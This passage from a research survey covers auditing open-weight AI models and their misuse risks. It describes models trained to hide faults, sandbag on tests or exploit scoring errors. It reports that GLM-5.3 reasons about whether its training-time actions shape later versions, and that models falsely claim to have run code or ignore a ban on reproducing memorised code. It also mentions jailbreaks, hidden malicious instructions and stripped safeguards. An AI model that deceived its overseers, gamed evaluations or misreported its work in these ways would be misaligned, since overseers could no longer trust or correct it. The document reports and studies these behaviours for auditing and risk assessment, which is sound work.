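A university group ran a similar experiment in October 2026 (Wang, Bau and Wallace, *How to Train Your Model Organism*). A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. The group trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical exam questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients.

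The auditor was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. It started with ten of the biased model's answers and could then write its own medical cases to test a theory. It then described any bias it had found, and an AI judge scored the description from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models three times each, with black-box access alone and with each of three white-box tools: honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the activations make the model likely to produce.

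All three tools helped auditors find the racial bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points.

Two of the audits show how tools that use a model's internals can help or mislead an auditor. In one, a model had picked the lowest dose for an Asian patient. The Jacobian lens showed words such as "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor correctly concluded that the model was underdosing. The auditor's score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In the other, a model favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. Under steering, it mentioned lithium, which was not in the case. The auditor suspected that the model habitually prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder, never tested whether the patient's age mattered, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

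The tools helped most with the biases that were easiest to find without them. When the models explained their biased answers step by step, 79% of the explanations in the racial-bias group used the patient's race, but only 9% of those in the age group used the patient's age. Black-box auditors also found the racial bias easiest to detect and the age bias hardest. They might have done better with more effort, since they used an average of only 3.4 of the 15 available turns.

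Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a behaviour can affect which tools seem to work. Some training methods damage a model's general abilities or make its reasoning look unnatural. They retrained 80 models released by other researchers, keeping the same hidden rules but using a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but a tool's poor result could partly reflect damage to the test model. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained models for such damage, and the models kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions.

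### Natural faults, stronger investigators and newer tools

Planted behaviours may not resemble the faults that models pick up in normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which could make the fault easier to find than one that arose gradually. Planted faults could also be harder to find, because most natural faults don't come with training designed to hide them.

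Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on both kinds. The auditor picks a suspected behaviour and trains the model on blatant examples of it, but updates only a small, random share of the parameters that such training would normally change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily. The measure is a ratio:

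R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training)

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, though only certain prompts reveal this. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had never got the model to do. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they were built on. The auditor must already suspect a behaviour to test for it, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

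This method requires permission to train the model but not access to its activations. Open weights allow it without restriction. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service. Kane and colleagues think these services could be adapted for such audits.

AuditBench's investigator was also a small model, and a better one might use the white-box tools more effectively. More attempts do help. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a single investigator found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

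Greater ability may not close the gap, though. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, both much stronger than Haiku 4.5, to try to provoke bad behaviour in other models. They gave these auditors records of how the target had behaved on related tests. The records had no consistent effect on how often the auditors provoked sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. They did help the auditors provoke cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the average score in one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. But most of that improvement remained when the auditors got only a short summary of the test. The auditors seem to have benefited more from being told what to look for than from the records.

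The tools have improved since AuditBench first appeared. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes such copies describe their own behaviour. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. These comparison figures seem to predate AuditBench's correction, so the add-on may not be better than text completion, which scored 58.0%.

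It also raises many false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. Its responses described this kind of behaviour 33.0% of the time, but also 15.8% of the time for comparable models without the fault. Making such an add-on takes a lot of compute, but they have released theirs, and using it on another fine-tuned copy of the same Llama model takes little.

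Anthropic's tool that describes activations in English did well in a different test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. With the tool, an investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could discover the underlying cause without seeing the training data, which earlier successful investigations had needed. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. The result with Anthropic's tool is better evidence for white-box access than anything in AuditBench, but it comes from a single model, and outsiders can't repeat the audit because that model is a version of Claude.

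## What outsiders have found in openly released models

The faults in AuditBench's models were artificial, but since 2019 outsiders have also been able to study real open-weight models and whatever faults those have. Most have used the weights to build something, and far fewer have looked for problems. The best-known audits needed little more than the models' outputs.

### What researchers do with weights

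The most careful count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group in Washington. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024). For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, then read them to see what the researchers had done with the model. Of the 557 papers, 258 described work that needed the weights. (A few papers used two models and count twice.)

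| Use | What the researchers did | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studied its weights, activations or architecture | 27% |
| Compression | Made it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Changed it in some other way, such as letting it read longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Trained it further on a large, general body of text | 8% |
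| Combination | Merged it with another model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how it ran on particular chips | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

Examining a model is the only use that comes close to auditing it. In 149 of the 174 papers that used fine-tuning, researchers trained the model on new data, usually to make it better at tasks such as chemistry or Chinese vocabulary. Some of the other work bears on safety. One group used a model's internals to design images that controlled its answers more than 80% of the time. Researchers in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to refusing harmful requests, and edited those layers to make the models harder to jailbreak.

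Miller and colleagues also looked at about 200 papers that mentioned the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. In 129 of them, the researchers had used the model, always by sending it prompts. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's service. The service's limit on training data fell from 1 GB to 512 MB during the CSET project, so a researcher who had planned around the old limit would have had to ask for an exception.

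The comparison is slightly biased toward open models because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted those models. It can't show what share of all research on open models depends on the weights. But it is good evidence that researchers use weights for many things that closed services don't allow.

Universities and other educational institutions contributed to 87% of the 258 papers and companies to 50%, often together. Researchers at US organizations worked on 65% of the papers and researchers in China on 38%, including 12% that both worked on. Britain and Canada followed with 6% each. Miller and colleagues attribute this geographic distribution partly to the general pattern of AI research and partly to their reliance on papers in English.

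Universities could take part because most of these models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and ran on one processor or a small cluster. The strongest open-weight models are now much larger. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in 2026, has about 750 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, storing its weights alone takes ten processors with 80 GB of memory each.

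### Audits without the developer's help

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the models on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government more often than the American models did.

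CAISI got all of these results by reading outputs, which it could have collected through DeepSeek's own service, but downloading the weights made the results easier to interpret. A commercial chatbot combines a language model with other parts, such as filters, web search and hidden instructions from the company, and an outsider can't tell which part is responsible for a given answer. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Because CAISI ran the models without these other parts, it could attribute the political slant to the weights rather than to a filter on DeepSeek's website. For the same reason, its figures don't describe DeepSeek's app, which may block some of the model's answers.

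METR, a nonprofit group in California, asked a narrower question in its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models: how long a task can the model finish without help? METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes them. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

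P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the agent would succeed on 88% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 12% of tasks four times as long.

The best DeepSeek model had a time horizon of about half an hour. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work on their own about as well as the leading models of late 2024. This method, too, needs only the models' outputs. METR has examined more than outputs in its work inside companies, under separate agreements.

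Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, made its finding by accident while reading transcripts from standard behavioural tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the reasoning the model writes out before it acts occasionally included passages about whether the current task might be part of training, and whether acting badly now would make later versions more likely to act badly. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

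In the examples Apollo found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. The worry is that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well throughout training so that training doesn't change those goals, and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman reported an ability that such deception would require. They don't claim that GLM-5.3 deceives in this way, and they didn't measure a rate of harm.

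Apollo needed the model's full written reasoning, but not its activations. Users of closed models often can't see even the full reasoning, because several companies show only a summary or none of it.

A fourth group, the security company Irregular, tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

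| Auditor | Models | Main finding | Did the audit need weights? | Developer's public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek | Much easier to misuse and hijack than American models | No, but they separated the model from the website's filters | None known |
| METR | DeepSeek and Qwen | As capable on long tasks as the leading models of late 2024 | No | None known |
| Apollo | GLM-5.3 | Sometimes reasons about how its actions will shape later versions | No, but it needed the full written reasoning | None known |
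| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks | No | None known |

The auditors could have done all four audits through a closed service that gave them enough access, but the developers could then have seen the tests, changed the model partway through or closed the auditors' accounts. Publishing the weights prevented this, which probably mattered more to these auditors than being able to look inside the models.

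Other audits do depend on the weights, or at least on permission to train the model, as Kane and colleagues' test of Qwen3.6 did.

### What the weights leave out

Irregular also planted security flaws in well-known open-source programs to test whether GLM-5.3 could find them. The model did well, but partly because it remembered the programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. Comparing that code with the altered version could reveal the planted flaw. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular forbade it.

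The transcripts showed that the model was remembering, but not how well it would do on code it had never seen. Irregular had no list of the code in the model's training data that it could use to choose a fair test. Michaelov and colleagues say this kind of unknown overlap between training and test material is the main reason open weights may not be enough for a reliable result.

Apollo met the same limit when it tried to explain its finding. Højmark and Newman guess that during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, the model got into the habit of working out how each task would be scored, and that the reasoning grew out of this habit. Testing the guess would require training transcripts, which Z.ai has. Højmark and Newman want outside evaluators to study models throughout training, not just at the end, and they urge any developer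 who finds such reasoning to disclose it.

A few developers publish what went into their models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with their weights, training data, code and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). One of its tools searches the training data for passages that match an Olmo answer word for word. Irregular had to infer this kind of copying in GLM-5.3 from the model's behaviour.

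Researchers have used Olmo to study causes that weights alone would hide:

- Jack Merullo and colleagues looked at how a 7-billion-parameter Olmo stores facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They counted how often the two names appeared together in the training data, and found that the model reliably formed a simple internal pattern for a type of fact once such pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times.
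- A group led from the Korean university KAIST took partly trained copies of Olmo, slipped invented facts into the next stretch of training, and measured how quickly the model learned and forgot them.
- Jacob Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints of a small Olmo and found that longer training can make a model worse to build on. After the same fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

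These studies resemble laboratory work on how faults arise, and none is an audit of a widely used product. An auditor could draw on them when a commercial model behaves oddly and its maker won't explain why.

### Checking the training itself

Even with Olmo, an outsider has to trust that the published data and recipe produced the published weights. Repeating the training doesn't confirm this, because the result never matches exactly. Computers round nearly every calculation, and the order of a sum changes the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

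Different chips add numbers in different orders, which causes small rounding differences that carry through the rest of training. An auditor who repeats the training will therefore get different weights even if the developer was honest, and may be unable to tell whether the differences come from the chips or from data the developer secretly added.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a model that avoids this problem. They work for Gensyn, a company that develops ways to spread AI training over many people's computers, so they have a commercial interest in training that strangers can verify. Their software does every sum in the same order on every supported chip. It also standardizes how chips round combined operations, treat numbers very close to zero and generate random numbers. The training text arrives in the same order however many machines are in use.

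An auditor can start from a published checkpoint, repeat one step of training on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record. If the record is accurate, the two match bit for bit. Gensyn released the data, the code, checkpoints saved every 100 steps and a program that does the check on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors.

One such computer could not repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people check different steps. The scheme needs good coverage. If auditors check a randomly chosen share p of the steps, their chance of catching at least one of k falsified steps is:

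1 − (1 − p)^k

Outsiders who check half of the training steps have a 97% chance of catching a developer who falsified five, but only a 50% chance if the developer falsified one. One falsified step could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a particular trigger. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of training examples can do this.

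A complete audit would prove that the published data produced the weights, but not that the data is harmless, since a developer could publish poisoned examples and hope that nobody reads them. OPEN-1B also has only 1.6 billion parameters, and doing sums in a fixed order slows training. No developer of a leading model is known to train this way.

### Whether weaker open models are good enough

Olmo and OPEN-1B are far less capable than the best closed models, so many researchers choose closed models. Michaelov and colleagues think most of these researchers shouldn't do so, and they describe two problems in addition to the credit assignment problem.

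Companies change their products, sometimes without announcing it. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy at telling whether a number is prime shifted by up to 60%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that an early form of this test used only prime numbers, so a model that had merely switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would seem to have lost the skill. Either way, a result from March no longer described the product in June. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. With an open-weight model, researchers can keep the exact copy they tested.

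A closed model returns text but usually not the probabilities behind it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that a camper without a pillow could fill a sweater with leaves but not with water. Both endings are unlikely, so the model may never write either. Someone with the weights can compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves" and "water". Asking the model which ending makes more sense is a different test, which favours models with more training in answering questions.

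Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is usually a poor reason to choose a closed model. They say the claim that only closed models are state of the art depends on comparisons that closed models don't properly support, because the company may have changed the product, or the product's score may come from a search tool rather than the model.

This answer is fair when the difference is a few points on a benchmark, but larger differences are harder to dismiss. Irregular found that GLM-5.3's results in October 2026 followed a progression it had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leaders. Anyone who waited for an open-weight model to show these abilities would have learned of them months after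 they appeared in closed models.

Michaelov and colleagues also allow exceptions that are important for oversight. One run of a closed model can prove that it can do something, so a single dangerous answer is a real finding even if nobody can reproduce it. They also think researchers studying how AI affects people should generally test the products people use. Their argument is strongest for general claims about how language models work, but a regulator who needs to know whether a particular closed product is safe can't find out by testing Olmo.

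### Who the auditors are and what changed

Five organizations published tests of GLM-5.3 in just over six weeks. CAISI published first, on 17 September 2026, and judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) followed on 29 September and found the model's safeguards easy to bypass. Apollo and Irregular published in October. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute released an evaluation that found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

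Outside groups rarely examine a closed model this quickly, and the four that tested this model's cyber abilities broadly agreed. But the five groups that examined it are a narrow set. Two are government bodies, one is a competitor and two are specialist testing organizations, and all are from the United States or countries friendly to it. Some also work with the leading American companies. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, lists contributions to the reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. Open release let these groups test a Chinese model without asking permission, but most of them already had the staff and money to audit AI systems.

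The outside auditors were independent of Z.ai but not neutral. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the US commerce secretary cited CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Because the weights are public, a sceptic can rerun such tests, which limits how far an auditor could distort the results. Chinese auditors have less access to American models, since the strongest ones are closed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested several American models in 2025, but it could not download the closed ones.

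It is hard to find a case where an outside audit led a developer to change an open-weight model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but it decided to do so before any of the five groups had published.

Outsiders have had more effect on other outsiders than on developers. In April 2025 Meta announced a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. People who compared the answers with those of the downloadable model noticed that Meta had entered a different version, tuned for conversation. LMArena added the public version, which ranked about 32nd, and tightened its rules, but Meta didn't change its model.

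Open weights also let outsiders repair a model without its developer's agreement. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776. The repair helped only people who used Perplexity's version, and the original remained available.

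## Misuse of open-weight models and the loss of central monitoring

Anyone who downloads a model, including people who want it to do harm, can retrain it as freely as Perplexity retrained R1, and the developer can't see them doing it. How much this matters depends on how much harm people do with open-weight models that they couldn't have done otherwise.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August, with more than 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have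 published a corrected version, but the copies already in use would have kept working as before.

| Control | Model that the developer hosts | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and look for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Limits and bans | The developer can check who customers are, limit their use and close accounts | There is no account to close |
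| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's servers | The user can leave them out |
| Updated safeguards | They reach every user at once | They reach only users who install them |
| Labels on AI-generated content | The developer can mark every image | The user can leave the marks out |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The copy keeps working |

Safety training works by changing a model's weights, so people who have the weights can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight language models already have versions with their safeguards disabled.

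Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of models with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Some monitoring moves from the developer to other companies. OpenRouter, for example, passes customers' requests to models that many companies run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights. If a company hosting one of these open models bans a customer, the customer can switch to another host or download the model.

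### Synthetic images of child abuse

The clearest evidence of harm concerns child sexual abuse material. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for generating it. Offenders can train such models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the photographed children again.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, publishes the most detailed counts of AI-generated material. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and analysts put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme category.

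These figures cover material from every kind of model, and they measure what analysts found, not how much exists. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that the video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. The totals imply that the charity found about a third fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024. Yet *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that it found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Changes in offending probably don't explain all of these swings, but the growth in video is too large to dismiss.

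Hosting a model prevents this kind of abuse only if the company uses its controls. In January 2026 xAI restricted image editing in Grok, its hosted chatbot, after people had used it to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. The company acted late, but it could still change the service, whereas nobody can restrict an image model running on an offender's own computer.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

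Evidence about fraud is weaker. Bengio and colleagues found that scams using AI-generated content are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Criminals also use both open-weight models and models hosted by companies. WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared on criminal forums in 2023, offered help with fraudulent business emails and reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other used Grok through xAI's paid service.

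In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described an attack on government officials with malware called LameHug. The malware used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write the commands it would run on the victim's computer. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The attackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could still have seen the requests and blocked them.

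A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used the smaller version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. Researchers at New York University had written PromptLock as an experiment and uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site, where ESET found it. It showed that such ransomware was possible, but it had no known victims.

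The best-documented large attack of 2025 involved a closed model. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity itself, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would have had logs to check. The public record therefore probably understates the misuse of open-weight models.

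The evidence from 2026 is also hard to attribute. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that criminals built an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. So many critical software flaws were disclosed in October that people began to speak of "Black October". But a disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and some of the increase presumably came from defenders using AI to find and fix flaws.

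Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that little had visibly changed in the month since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He took this as evidence against predictions of disaster. By 30 October, he largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He still expected society to cope, but thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes software companies would have to make.

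### Marginal risk

Closed models and ordinary software also help criminals, so a count of misuse can't show how much harm open release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models that people should judge a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can calculate either figure precisely, so Kapoor and colleagues set out six things that an assessment should cover:

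1. the threat, including who would carry it out and how
2. how much of this harm already happens without open models
3. how well existing defences work
4. evidence that open models add to the harm
5. how easily people could defend against the addition
6. the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

They found that most earlier studies of misuse left out several of these.

An important part of the comparison is how long ago a closed model could do the same thing. The research group Epoch AI tracks this lag, and Mozilla estimated it from METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete. AISI compared models on hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, separated tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

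| What was compared | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Tests with secret questions | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |

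The last two rows suggest that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers tune for them. In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months. AISI's newer figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

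Epoch AI's test on Firefox is a useful case for Kapoor and colleagues' method. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and someone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert describes the result as a website that could copy files from the computer of a Firefox user who simply visited it.

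The threat isn't new, since skilled attackers have long studied published fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws they repair. Closed models had reached about the same level of hacking ability six or seven months earlier, but they were less useful to attackers because the companies running them could refuse hacking requests, log them and close accounts. GLM-5.3 makes this ability available cheaply and without monitoring, including to people who couldn't do the work themselves.

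Defences limit the harm these attacks can cause. An attacker must still get people to visit the site, and the attack stops working once they install the update. Mozilla could also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. The marginal risk for Firefox therefore looks real but limited. It would be larger for equipment that owners rarely update, such as hospital machines. The main uncertainty is whether people with less expertise than Epoch AI's researchers could get the same results. This was a laboratory test, and Epoch AI didn't use the attacks on anyone.

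Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

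Bengio and colleagues warn that assessing only marginal risk can overlook how small increases add up. If each new open-weight model raised the risk of some harm by 5% over the previous one, every developer could fairly call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk would be 63% higher.

### Filtering data and testing for the worst case

Developers have tried to reduce the risk before release, while they still control the model. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning dangerous information. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on text filtered to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the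 others on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the filtered models on the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which made filtering more than ten times as effective as the defences added after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

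Results since then have been mixed. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research in 2026 and concluded that filtering works best when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxic language. They doubt it will work well for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes these results hard to compare.

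*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss was safe to release. The company trained private copies to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. The copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level the company classed as high risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but OpenAI judged that it didn't substantially advance the state of the art and released the weights in August 2025.

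This argument about marginal risk was better than one based on testing the model with its safeguards in place. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its answer holds only for the training methods it tried, while people can develop better ones after the release. The comparison with o3 also doesn't cover the stronger open-weight models that other developers have published since. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered their work on the 2026 models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with hacking tasks without refusing when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it.

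### A framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which gives detailed advice on when to release weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) ask developers to consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after someone has modified it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer loses its controls.

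The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or giving access to approved researchers first.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong here, only hosts, governments and possible victims can reduce the harm.

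Tse and colleagues also claim that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying them takes expensive hardware and expertise. The claim has some merit, since GLM-5.3 is far too large for most home computers.

Attackers don't need to own the hardware that runs an open-weight model, because they can rent it or use a careless host. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The criminals Markovic describes paid nothing because they used other people's models. Hardware requirements also limit misuse only temporarily. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor trailed the best models by a year or less.

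Tse and colleagues themselves weaken the claim by pointing out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else. Later users then need no expertise, only enough computing power to run it.

The framework gives no numerical thresholds and relies on developers to judge their own models. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because security partners tested it before Z.ai offered it more widely and then published the weights, but they don't say which of the framework's zones it belongs in. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would use the two-week delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. However, the safeguards did little to hinder Anthropic's and Irregular's testers.

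Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose withholding the most capable models from public download and having independent bodies, rather than developers, decide which models those are.

### Whether interpretability research helps attackers

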